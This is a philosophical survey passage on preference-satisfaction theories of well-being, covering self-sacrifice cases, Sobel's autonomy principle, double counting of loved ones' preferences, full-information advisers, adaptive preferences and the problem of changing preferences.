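Overvold's example was a father who wants to kill himself so that his life insurance will pay for his children's education. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) adds a case from Stephen Darwall that avoids questions about the harm of death. Sheila has a degenerative disease that will leave her with severe memory loss. A fairly cheap medicine would cure it without side effects, but she would rather give the money to help rebuild a war-ravaged city. If she does, she will end up ill and confused about where her money has gone. An inclusive theorist has to say that giving the money away is best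 for her.

An inclusive theorist can at least deny that he is accusing Sheila of selfishness. As Sobel explains, he doesn't have to claim that people always aim at their own good. He can say that Sheila cares about the city purely for its own sake, and that her caring is what makes its rebuilding good for her. But on his account she still can't care about the city out of proportion to what its rebuilding does for her own life, and she seems to do exactly that.

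This is awkward for Harsanyi, who accused hedonists of leaving no room for true altruism. A theorist who defines people's good by all their informed preferences has to say that parents who give up their own pleasure for their children are better off for it, while a hedonist about well-being can at least say that they are worse off.

Mariqueo-Russell identifies five assumptions behind Overvold's argument: that all desires count towards well-being, that self-sacrifice always lowers it, that only desires can motivate altruistic acts, that satisfying present desires as far as possible is always best for a person, and that desires move people in proportion to their strength. A preference theorist can avoid Overvold's conclusion by rejecting any one of these. Mariqueo-Russell rejects the last, arguing that self-sacrifice occurs when an altruistic desire moves someone more than its strength would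 suggest. Sheila may want her health more than she wants the city rebuilt and still give the money away.

That could well be true of somebody who acts on a rush of pity. But suppose Sheila thinks it over for a month, ranks the city first and never wavers. Anyone who insists that her desire for health was stronger all along needs a measure of strength other than her considered ranking. Harsanyi doesn't have one, since he thinks only a person's preferences reveal her priorities.

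### Sobel's dilemma

Sobel uses self-sacrifice in a larger argument against welfarist consequentialists, who hold that morality requires us to promote people's well-being and nothing else. He assumes that everyone is well informed, so that nobody can blame the problem on ignorance. He says that either all of a person's preferences count towards her well-being or only some do.

Suppose all of a person's preferences count towards her well-being, including those about things beyond her own life. Consequentialist morality sometimes requires her to accept less for herself so that others can have more. To be willing to do this, she has to care about total well-being in a way that isn't already part of her own good. But all her concerns have already been counted as part of her own good, so she has none left to motivate her to accept a result that differs from what she wants. The economist Kenneth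 Arrow quoted with approval a description of an official who is more or less ethically neutral and whose one aim in life is to implement other citizens' values. Sobel thinks this description shows the difficulty, because ordinary citizens could not care about the theorist's rule for combining their preferences, and the theorist has to invent an unlikely sort of person who can.

Counting all of a person's preferences also penalises altruists. In a case that Sobel takes from Allan Gibbard, Desdemona and Iago have a cake to share. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would gladly eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers to divide it equally because she thinks that is fair. An observer who treats their preferences alike might split the difference between their first choices. Desdemona would then get a quarter of the cake and Iago three-quarters, only because she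 was fair-minded and he was not.

Things get worse if Desdemona accepts the observer's theory. She believes a quarter is the right share for her, so she comes to prefer a quarter. Under the theory, this changes what is good for her, and the observer must split the difference again, this time between a quarter and nothing. She gets an eighth, then a sixteenth, and after n rounds her share is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches zero. The process stops only if she most wants Iago to have the whole cake. Arrow admitted in 1987 that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but said he found it hard to state a coherent position. Sobel adds that the same thing can happen within one life. If a woman at thirty wants what is best for her life as a whole, and at fifty wants everything for herself at fifty, an observer who splits the difference will favour the fifty-year-old.

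If only some preferences count, Desdemona can have her half, because the observer considers her appetite for cake and ignores her sense of fairness. It also becomes possible for Sheila to sacrifice herself. But a person's well-being no longer includes everything that matters to her, and Sobel thinks this removes much of the reason for promoting it. People thought morality should promote well-being both because doing so makes lives go better and because it seems to let each person decide for herself what matters. An observer can't appeal to the second reason if he advances someone's career knowing that she would rather he saved the forest.

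Sobel compares the welfarist consequentialist to a waiter whose customer orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if she ignored her health, and she says ice cream. He brings it and claims not to have imposed his own view, because she did say she wanted it. Similarly, someone alone on a desert island, whose choices affect nobody else, might rather finish some project than do what is best for her. A welfarist consequentialist has to say that finishing the project would be morally wrong.

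A welfarist can accept that well-being is only part of what matters to people, as long as they can say which part it is and why observers should promote only that part.

### Where to draw the line

The obvious proposal is to leave moral preferences out of well-being. Mill did something similar when he compared pleasures, setting aside any preference that came from a feeling of moral obligation. The proposal is attractive because it still accounts for both Desdemona's appetite, which counts toward her well-being, and fairness, which the observer considers when he divides the cake.

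Sobel replies that many preferences are neither moral nor about the person's own well-being. People want their country or their university department to do well, and want this more strongly than its success could benefit them. He imagines developing a preference for maximising the well-being of people named David, which would hardly be a moral preference but would have no direct connection with his own well-being either. Some moral convictions don't fit the division either. A person who believes it is wrong to kill one to save several prefers that such killings not happen. Simply adding up benefits doesn't reflect her conviction, so an observer who does this has to treat it as a personal taste to preserve the division. Sobel thinks this badly misunderstands what motivates her.

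Other philosophers look at what the preference is about. Parfit describes a "Success Theory" on which only preferences about one's own life count. Overvold offers a more precise test: a desire counts only if its object could not obtain at a time when the person did not exist. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so on this test the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. But the test depends too much on wording, since the desire "that my spouse be happy" passes simply because I must exist to have a spouse. Overvold therefore adds that the reason for the desire must lie in the person's own essential involvement. This excludes simply wanting a spouse to be happy but still counts wanting to be the cause of that happiness.

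In mixed cases, the person would benefit only to the extent that bringing the thing about, or witnessing it, matters more to her than its happening at all. If the retired teacher would be just as content for an anonymous donor to restore the organ after she had moved away, the restoration does not benefit her by Overvold's test.

But the test includes preferences that it should exclude. Sobel mentions the resolve to keep one's promises or not to kill. These are about what *I* do, but people usually regard them as moral limits on the pursuit of their own good. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of wanting not to commit tax fraud. By this test, a taxpayer who satisfies that desire seems to have benefited herself, even though people are tempted to cheat partly because honesty costs them money.

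The test also excludes too much. Heathwood argues that if a fan deeply wants her team to win, the victory is surely good for her, even though her desire isn't about her. A hedonist would always count her pleasure in the victory. Similarly, devoted parents seem to benefit, at least sometimes, when their children do well.

Heathwood prefers to solve the problem of the stranger by requiring that a person be aware that her preference is satisfied. Parfit gains nothing because the stranger recovers without his knowledge, and it is more plausible that he would benefit if he heard the news. The fan also benefits if she learns the score. But the requirement implies that an affair does a husband no harm if he never discovers it and it never affects his experience. A preference theorist who accepts this loses one of the main advantages he claimed over hedonists, who have to say the same about the man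 whose colleagues laugh at him behind his back. Some philosophers would rather say that the recovery benefits Parfit even though he never hears of it. In any case, the requirement doesn't help with the rain forest, because the woman who chose it knows that it is still standing.

### Being disposed and being attracted

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, treats self-sacrifice differently. He thinks altruistic and moral desires can contribute to a person's well-being, but only if what she wants genuinely attracts her. A person can also want something in a merely behavioural sense, in that she is disposed to act to get it. He borrows Warren Quinn's case of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. Radio Man wants to turn radios on only in this behavioural sense, without any enthusiasm, and it is hard to see how he benefits when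 he succeeds.

Ordinary people are sometimes in this position too. In an example of Justin Gosling's, a man who has worked all morning is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. The man reluctantly visits him instead. He chose the visit freely, so in the behavioural sense he wanted it more than the walk, yet he would naturally say that he didn't want to go at all.

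A simpler reply to Overvold does without this distinction. A preference theorist can say that the best option for a person is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires across her life, which may not be the one she now prefers. On this view, a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others makes a sacrifice because he loses decades of further satisfactions, even though he does what he most wants. Heathwood thinks this reply works for the trolley case but fails for a case about pizza. Two friends each secretly crave the last slice, and one says he is full and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening. He has made a small sacrifice, even though he never wishes he had chosen otherwise and loses no future satisfactions by going without.

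Heathwood explains that having the slice himself appealed to the man, but his friend's having it did not. If only attraction counts, he acted against his interest by giving it away. If he had been delighted to see his friend eat it, or ashamed at the thought of taking it, giving it away might have been best for him. So the same generous act can leave one person worse off but not another. That seems true to life, and it improves on theories that exclude altruistic desires altogether.

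Heathwood's account also affects how to measure the strength of a desire. Lois is visiting a museum and hears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and she would give up nearly anything else she wants that day to avoid it. If hypothetical choices measure the strength of a desire, she has just acquired a very strong one and had it satisfied, yet her day is no better. Heathwood can explain this because Lois knows that there are no dinosaurs and feels nothing about the possibility.

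The distinction doesn't settle the whole scope problem, and Heathwood doesn't claim it does. He says in a note that his answer to Parfit's stranger lies elsewhere. It has to, because Parfit's sympathy could involve as much genuine attraction as any desire for himself. The rain forest is a harder case. If the woman chose it from a cool sense of duty, her choice was a sacrifice. If she loves the forest more than her career, Heathwood's view suggests that she benefited from the choice, at least if her regrets about the career don't outweigh her delight. This won't satisfy people who already suspected that loving something isn't the same as benefiting from it.

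Heathwood's theory also isn't a preference theory in Harsanyi's sense. All things considered, the man with the pizza preferred that his friend have the slice, and he continued to prefer it. An observer who gives him the slice for his own good overrules that preference, however well the observer understands his cravings. The observer may be right about the man's well-being, but he still has to explain why he should act on that and ignore what the man prefers. This is Sobel's question again, and a better account of which preferences count toward well-being doesn't answer it.

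### Letting the person direct her own weight

Sobel answers that the observer should let the person decide. When people choose a film together, "I'd like us to see A" can mean that A is the film the group ought to see, all things considered. It can also mean "I vote for A, but let's see whichever film wins". Sobel calls the second a preference as *input*, and he thinks Desdemona's trouble came from confusing the two. She thought the observer was asking how she would divide the cake if it were up to her. If she had known that he would combine her answer with Iago's, she could have said truthfully that she would like the whole cake. Iago also claimed all of it, so splitting the difference would have given each of them half, which she thought fair.

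Sobel calls his proposal the autonomy principle. When others take an informed person into account, she decides what they should promote, provided she understands how they will combine her choice with everyone else's. She can choose her well-being, her most basic needs, the rain forest or some mixture, but she can't change how much weight her choice gets. Sobel admits that people might try to vote strategically, by asking for the whole cake when they only want half. He suggests limiting the principle to things people want as ends in themselves, so that a person could withhold a concern but couldn't make one up.

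Sobel's principle concerns what others should promote on a person's behalf, whereas Harsanyi's similarly named principle of preference autonomy concerns what is good for her. Sobel denies that what others should promote always deserves the name "well-being". For example, someone may want to achieve something without any help. She wouldn't put this goal forward for others to promote, but her life could still go better if she achieved it.

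Sen also thinks an observer should attend to more than well-being. He distinguishes a person's well-being from her *agency*, her success in pursuing all her considered goals, whether or not they are for her own benefit. The distinction builds on one he drew earlier between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone else is suffering makes you suffer, your concern is sympathy, and helping him also helps you. If the knowledge doesn't pain you, but you think his suffering is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sobel accepts the contrast but warns that feelings don't divide so neatly between the two, since people often feel pain at another's pain precisely because they are morally decent.

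With Sen's distinction, the trustees of the hardship fund can ask about, and care about, both how the retired teacher is doing and how her project is doing. Unlike Sobel, Sen does not let her decide which of the two they should attend to. He argues that an idealist's willingness to sacrifice his well-being completely for a cause doesn't make it all right for others to ignore his well-being so long as the cause is safe.

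Sobel calls it a powerful objection that an idealist who gives all his weight to the rain forest has none left to protect him from somebody who would enjoy hurting him. He suggests an amendment on which others must always take a person's basic needs into account, and the autonomy principle governs everything beyond those needs. An idealist who prefers the forest to great coffee can't complain if nobody considers his coffee, even if good coffee would make his life better. The amendment is sensible, but it means that observers sometimes have to give weight to something the person decided not to put forward. Sobel also worries about people who ask for nothing because others have taught them that they don't deserve anything. He doubts that such preferences are autonomous.

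### Counting one child twice

Suppose an official has one free place at a summer music school. Beth would gain 6 units of well-being from it, and Carl, who has no family, would gain 10. Assume for now that the official can make such comparisons. If he goes by well-being alone, he gives the place to Carl. But Beth has a mother, who has nothing to gain from the place herself and cares about Beth's good as much as Beth does. If the mother uses her own weight in the decision to support Beth, the official has to add another 6 for her. Beth's total is then 12 to Carl's 10, so she gets the place even though Carl would benefit more. If a grandfather cared as much and did the same, her total would rise to 18.

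The mother might also be happy to see Beth go. If her happiness is worth 1 unit, the official should add it because it is a real benefit in her own life, making the total 7 against Carl's 10. But adding a second 6 on the mother's behalf counts Beth's benefit twice. A child's claim would then grow with the number of people who love her, and Carl would be at a disadvantage because nobody loves him.

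In 1977, Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding external preferences, which are preferences about the goods and opportunities that other people get. According to Sobel, by 1988 Harsanyi was following Dworkin closely and excluding benevolent preferences as well as malicious ones. In Harsanyi's 1992 paper, a mother's concern for her family can belong in her own utility function, so that Beth's success is good for the mother, but the official must leave that concern out of the social utility function. In the example, the official is again comparing 6 with 10, with perhaps 1 more for the mother's happiness.

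This protects Carl, but if nearly everything the mother cares about concerns Beth, the official now gives almost no weight to what matters to the mother. The exclusion also doesn't cover the rain forest if external preferences are about what other people get. Harsanyi excludes "extraneous" preferences as well, which would cover a forest on the other side of the world, but it is less clear what he should say about one at the end of the chooser's street. Unlike in Beth's case, counting one woman's concern for the forest doesn't count anything twice if nobody else has put the forest forward.

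Sobel's proviso that people understand the aggregation prevents accidental double counting without excluding anything, but it doesn't prevent deliberate double counting. Desdemona was trying to be impartial, so once she sees that the observer has already counted Iago, she has no reason to count him again. But Beth's mother isn't trying to be impartial. She knows that the official has counted Beth once, and she wants him to count her again.

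Sobel can reply that the mother is using her own weight, which she could have used for herself. He compares a person's weight to a fixed slice of society's pie. Suppose the official had £300 and gave £100 each to the mother, Beth and Carl. If the mother passed her share to Beth, Beth would have £200, but Carl would still have his £100, so he would have no reason to complain. The single place at the music school is different because the official pools everyone's weight to decide who gets it, and Carl loses out because of the mother's weight. Sobel's comparison therefore supports the autonomy principle when people have separate shares. When they compete for the same thing, a defender of the principle must either limit how much weight people can give one another or accept that being loved strengthens a person's claim.

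### Help with a life and help with a cause

A welfarist's best reply is that other people owe us help with our lives, but not with all our causes. Thomas Nagel writes that if he has a headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, not everyone has a reason to want him to succeed. Sen says society may have a special responsibility to make sure nobody starves, but no similar responsibility to help a man put up a statue of his hero. Scanlon makes the same point about a man who would go hungry to build a monument to his god. The welfarist can add that an observer can ignore a person's wish to save the rain forest and still care about the forest. If it is worth saving, the observer should save it for the sake of the people and animals that depend on it, and he would have that reason even if the person had never heard of it.

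Sobel accepts much of this but thinks it proves too much. Climbing Kilimanjaro might do more for a person's well-being than curing her headache. If others still have more reason to cure the headache, then well-being isn't the right thing for them to promote either, and they should promote something narrower, such as basic needs. Consequentialists can't comfortably adopt that view, because they think a person should treat herself as she treats others. They would have to tell the woman on the desert island to put her basic needs ahead of things that matter more to her.

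His other answer is that the reply rests on confusing the size of a person's share with what she does with it. The statue-builder's devotion may give him no claim to extra help, but if society already owes him a certain amount, it isn't clear why he must take it as food. On this argument, if the trustees would have spent £500 on the teacher's heating oil, they should let her have £500 for organ pipes instead. The fund spends the same either way, so nobody else gets less.

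The trustees could answer that they owed her help with the cold, which costs £500, rather than the money itself. If she would rather stay cold, they have no reason to give her the money and should offer it to someone else whose house is cold. Whether they are right depends on why they owed her anything. If the fund were a pension that she had paid into, she could spend her share on the organ and they would have no business objecting. But a hardship fund pays people to relieve their hardship, and that reason doesn't justify paying for the organ.

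## Uninformed, adapted and changing preferences

The teacher's preference for organ pipes is a poor guide to her own good because so much of it concerns other people. But even a preference entirely about a person's own life can mislead an observer. The person may not know what she is choosing between, may have stopped wanting something only because she couldn't have it, or may be about to lose the preference. Theorists who identify her good with what she prefers usually respond by replacing her current preferences with ones she would have or will have.

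### What an adviser would have to know

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. According to full-information accounts, her good depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which Harsanyi rejected in the case of the addict, is an account of this kind. Brandt allowed only facts into the procedure. Nobody may praise or scold the patient, appeal to authority or use evaluative language, because the aim is to learn how information alone affects a desire. He expected it to weaken some common desires, such as an excessive desire for money in someone who was deprived as a child.

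In 1986 Peter Railton changed the question to what a fully informed version of a person would want his *actual* self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so drinking it will make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows this, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, though Lonnie-Plus needn't want any himself.

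The change matters because becoming informed can alter a person's tastes as well as his beliefs. Harsanyi discusses Griffin's example of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If the man's informed preferences include a strong liking for caviar, and we measure his good by those preferences, then eating caviar tonight would benefit him greatly, even though he would hate it. Harsanyi answers that Griffin has described the informed preference carelessly. The man's informed preferences include a strong liking for eating caviar *with a trained palate* and no liking for eating it with an untrained one, so eating it tonight would not benefit him.

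This seems right, and Railton's adviser would agree, since he knows Lonnie's palate. But Harsanyi has made the man's tastes part of the options, so an observer can also ask whether the man would be better off *acquiring* a taste for caviar. The question is trivial for caviar, but not for a career or a religion.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. A list of facts may be enough to choose between two medicines, but to choose between two lives the adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside. Suppose he finds out by living them one after another, and one is the life of a villager who has never wondered about anywhere else. If he comes to it after forty years in a big city, he can't experience it as she does, because not knowing about the city is part of what her life is like.

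The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He would then remember loving the village as a villager and finding it stifling as a visitor from the city. To weigh these memories he needs attitudes of his own, and Sobel sees no reason to trust the attitudes that would emerge from such a strange experience. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

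In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) raises a similar worry about the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each of these lives develops some sensibilities and stifles others, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that he would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

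Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to care what he wants for her. Suppose a woman's bluntness hurts her friends. To understand how, the adviser has to empathise with them, and if she can't do that herself, she may not care about his wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order chocolate pie. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, likes the idea that a person's good depends on something in herself, but he too doubts that the motivations of such a different being could be relevant to it. The adviser was meant to keep a person's good connected with her own concerns, but Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, notes that critics think the idealisation breaks this connection.

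Norlin objects that Rosati doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible, and that whether real people would care about his advice is an empirical question. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs. An adviser who may make mistakes could use any of the procedures that Sobel rejects. This is a good reply for someone who treats the adviser as a source of evidence. But on a full-information account, the adviser's wishes *make* things good for the person, so it is unclear what he could be mistaken about. A commenter on the post makes the better suggestion that neither of two lives is better for a person if some equally informed versions of her recommend one and some recommend the other. A preference theorist can accept this, but must then give up a complete ranking of lives.

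David Enoch raised a related problem in 2005, in a passage quoted by a reader in the comments on Gwern's post. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, we would have no reason to do this. Similarly, if a person's preferences make things good for her, we seem to have no reason to improve them first. The best answer appeals to cases like Sobel's example of someone who would love pineapple if he tried it. Until he tries it, what he dislikes is something he imagines. Information corrects what the preference is about, which gives a preference theorist a reason to want preferences to be informed without assuming an independent standard of what is good.

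### Settling for less than full information

Fumagalli gives up the fully informed adviser. He distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal ones, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. By this classification, Harsanyi's 1977 theory is an ideal theory, a kind Fumagalli calls untenable. Fumagalli requires only reasonably accurate information about the available options and reasonable consistency, and how much of each he requires depends on the person and the choice. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept something like this, since Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information.

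Fumagalli defends this modest version against five objections. Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that economists assume a rational agent is hidden inside every muddled chooser. Sugden himself would rather respect unconsidered preferences as they stand. Fumagalli answers that an observer can identify informed preferences without assuming such an agent. He borrows a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a shopper will pay up to £4 for a mug when it stands on one shelf and up to £7 when it stands on another. By this test, she is better off buying the mug at £3 and better off without it at £9, but the observer can't say which is better at £5.

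Fumagalli also uses the shopper to answer the objection that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences from inconsistent choices. He replies that an observer can often at least set limits on what those preferences could be. He also cites experiments in which people whose choices were circular were willing to revise them once they noticed. This matters because people with circular preferences are easy to exploit. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay £1 for each improvement. If she starts with A and swaps it for C, then B, then A again, she ends up with what she had at the start and is £3 poorer.

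Another objection is that no amount of information makes satisfying a preference good for the person who has it. Part of Fumagalli's reply is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show that satisfying informed preferences *constitutes* well-being. To compare the payoffs, an observer needs a measure other than the preferences he is testing. Someone who thinks informed preferences are merely good evidence of well-being can accept this part of the reply.

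His conditions also let through a person who knows what her options are, ranks them consistently, and has learned to want very little.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preference formation. The fox would have liked the grapes if he could have had them, and he stops wanting them only because he can't reach them. An observer who goes by the fox's new preferences will conclude that being unable to reach the grapes did him no harm.

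Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from the deliberate effort of a Stoic who trains himself to want less. The fox doesn't decide to change his tastes or notice that they have changed. Elster also distinguished it from learning. Suppose a woman prefers country life, moves to the city, and comes to prefer the city. If she moves back and prefers the country again, she is probably adapting to wherever she lives. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something from living in both places.

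Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. A landless labourer or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant discontent would make life unbearable. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows were probably worse off, since widows in India tended to have poor food and medical care.

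The survey shows how inaccurately people can report their own condition, but it was about health, not preferences. If the widows were wrong about a medical fact, a theorist of informed preferences can correct for the mistake. Contentment also differs from a preference ranking, since a labourer who is cheerful on one meal a day may still prefer two. Sen's argument is therefore strongest against measuring well-being by happiness or intensity of desire, and weaker against asking what people would choose from a wider set of options. Both approaches have a problem when a woman who has never been to school accepts this and says she would turn down schooling for herself.

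People often adapt their preferences harmlessly, so adaptation alone seems a poor reason to discount hers. A runner whose knees give out takes up chess and gradually stops caring about races. The process may be as unconscious as the fox's, but hardly anyone would say that he should still want to run. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, suggests that coercion, oppression or "unduly limiting" circumstances might discredit a change of preference. This distinguishes the woman from the runner, but an observer needs a standard for which limits are undue, and the obvious one is that schooling is important for a good life while running races isn't.

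Sometimes, though, the origin of a preference discredits it without any such standard. Harsanyi describes someone who dislikes a new acquaintance only because the man's accent recalls a bad teacher from years ago. This person would presumably be embarrassed to learn the reason, and might well give the man a chance. An observer can test the woman's preference in a similar way, by telling her how her upbringing may have shaped her view of schooling and letting her try some classes. If she then changes her mind, he has found fault with her earlier preference by her own standards.

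But she may agree that her upbringing gave her this preference and be grateful for it, as many people are for the upbringing that made them love books. The observer then has to accept her preference or say that education would be good for her anyway. So an observer can fault a preference for its origin without a theory of the good if the person would disown it on learning that origin. Otherwise, the observer needs some view of what is good for people, or at least of what is just.

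In practice, a view about justice may be enough for the trustees of the hardship fund to offer the teacher a warm house, without deciding whether years of cold have distorted what she wants. If she accepts and never wants to go back, she may have learned the value of warmth, or she may only have grown used to comfort, in which case her later preference is as adapted as her earlier one.

### The pill

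St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A woman loves her husband, her friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and her life is going very well. Someone offers her a pill that will remove all these attachments and leave her wanting only to read about science, which she will do happily for the rest of her life. She will have no false beliefs, and she won't want to go back. Suppose her lifetime satisfaction would be 80 without the pill and 100 with it, even after a deduction for the desires she abandons.

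Theories that measure her good by lifetime satisfaction imply that the pill would be better for her. Many people would still refuse it. John Rawls complained that such theories treat people as "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty for more satisfaction. St. Jules rejects forcing the pill on her, and he also thinks that taking it would be worse *for her* if she prefers to keep her attachments.

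If an observer judges the pill by the preferences she will have later, he should give it to her, because she will be glad she took it. Parfit's case of an addictive drug, which Raibley discusses, makes this conclusion look worse. The drug causes a very strong desire each morning for another injection, which is always available and brings neither pleasure nor pain. If every satisfied desire adds to a person's good in proportion to its strength, Parfit could improve almost anyone's life by getting them addicted. Judging by later preferences may not even produce a consistent answer. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't.

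Judging by earlier preferences protects her marriage but gives those preferences too much weight. Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he no longer wants to at fifty, buying him a ticket does him no good. Harsanyi tries to avoid this problem by measuring a person's good only by her *present* informed preferences. The childhood plan then has no weight when the man is fifty, and the woman's preferences before she takes the pill count against taking it.

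Preferences about which preferences to have seem to handle more cases. Voorhoeve argues that these are central to most lives, because loving a friend involves wanting to go on loving her, and being committed to art involves wanting to keep one's appreciation of it. In Harsanyi's example, a lonely man realises that his life would be richer with friends. At first he wants friends for his own sake, but he sees that he will gain most if he comes to care about them for theirs, so he sets out to change himself. He approves of the change in advance, whereas the woman in the pill example would hate to become someone who didn't care about her husband.

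Changes in ordinary taste cause little trouble either. Voorhoeve describes a woman who wants fish for her birthday dinner but prefers steak by the time it arrives. If her main wish throughout is to enjoy herself, an observer can safely order the steak.

The difficulty returns when preferences about preferences also change. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who thinks that a life devoted to art is better than any other. He could become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores how well each outcome satisfies a given set of preferences, from 0 for the worst outcome by those preferences to 1 for the best. By Paul's present preferences, his life as an artist scores 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. By the preferences he would have as a banker, the banker's life scores 1. An observer who judges each life by the preferences Paul has while living it would say that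 he gains by becoming a banker (from 0.8 to 1), while one who judges both lives by his present preferences would say that he loses (from 0.8 to 0.3).

Voorhoeve sets the end of each scale at 1, so the first comparison doesn't show that the banker's 1 stands for more well-being than the artist's 0.8. Showing that would require a further comparison between the two outlooks. The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers, though, because Paul's ranking of the two lives will reverse after the change.

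Averaging doesn't help much. Suppose Paul holds his artist's values for thirty years and his banker's values for ten, and the observer weights them by time. If the banker scores the artist's life at 0, that life averages ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0 = 0.6, and the banker's life averages ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 1 = 0.475. The observer would have to tell a contented banker that he would be better off as a struggling artist. Voorhoeve concludes that no preference measure fully respects people's own view of their good, and he suggests a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in their main endeavours. The list is useful for comparing claims on public funds, but Paul might do about equally well on it in either career.

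An observer who has to act may not need a single verdict on Paul's whole life, because he can go by what Paul wants to become at the time. He then won't push Paul into banking while Paul is an artist, or back into art once he is a banker. Voorhoeve would rightly object that this gives no stable account of how well Paul's life is going. It also seems to favor people who act first. If someone slips the pill into the woman's tea, an observer who arrives the next day has no reason, on this approach, to give her an antidote she doesn't want, though he can still say that the person who drugged her wronged her. Arneson thinks that after such an accident we should be neither glad nor sad for her sake, but anyone who knew her husband would find that hard to accept.

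St. Jules wants to say that she has lost something. He defends "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. On these views, the pill frustrates her attachments, and her new pleasure in science doesn't make up for this. (He thinks the question could become practical if people learn to reprogram artificial minds.) Such a view explains why Parfit's drug is no benefit, but it has trouble with education. A teacher who gives a child a love of music creates a preference and helps to satisfy it. Most people think the child is better off, even if music fulfils no wish she already had. St. Jules considers letting new preferences count when the gain is large enough, but he thinks this still imposes something on people. Without some such allowance, his view has difficulty explaining how the teacher benefits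 the child.

### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson avoid most of these repairs. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), they deny that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed ones, constitutes her well-being. They propose that her preferences are *evidence* of it when she is seeking her own benefit and is well informed (or, as they put it in a passage Fumagalli quotes, a good judge of what is good for her).

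The retired teacher, who was thinking of the village, fails the first condition, and Ron, who wanted the wrong medication, fails the second. The woman who refuses schooling may be seeking her own benefit, but she has no experience of schooling, so her refusal is weak evidence of what it would do for her. Paul's earlier and later preferences conflict, and an observer can treat both as evidence without treating either as decisive.

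The evidential view is more flexible than any of the preference theories, but it depends heavily on what "well informed" means. According to Fumagalli, Alexander Sarch argues in a 2015 critical note on Hausman and McPherson that preference theories requiring full information "become unilluminating" if that information includes the true theory of well-being. The evidential view faces the same difficulty. If a well-informed person must know what well-being is, it is almost trivial that she will prefer what is good for her when she seeks her own good. But if she need only know ordinary facts about her options, her preferences may be poor evidence. A woman who thinks only pleasure matters could know all the ordinary facts and still neglect friendship. If friendship is good for her in itself, her preferences will mislead an observer.

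Hausman and McPherson can reply that nobody needs a complete theory of well-being to see that a sober adult is usually a better judge of her own interests than a distant official. People check a doctor's track record without a philosophical definition of health. But they can do this because they agree that recovering from pneumonia is a good result. An observer who wants to check how well preferences indicate well-being also needs something to compare those preferences with.

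### Two comparisons of choice and well-being

Economists have compared what people choose with what they say about their happiness or satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented 2,699 people with pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater happiness or satisfaction with life. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and allowed only six.

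The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. Agreement ranged from below 50 per cent to above 95, depending on the scenario, the group of respondents and the measure of well-being. Since there were only two options, random answers would have agreed about half the time. The disagreements followed a pattern, since people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to predict their choices even after the researchers took expected well-being into account.

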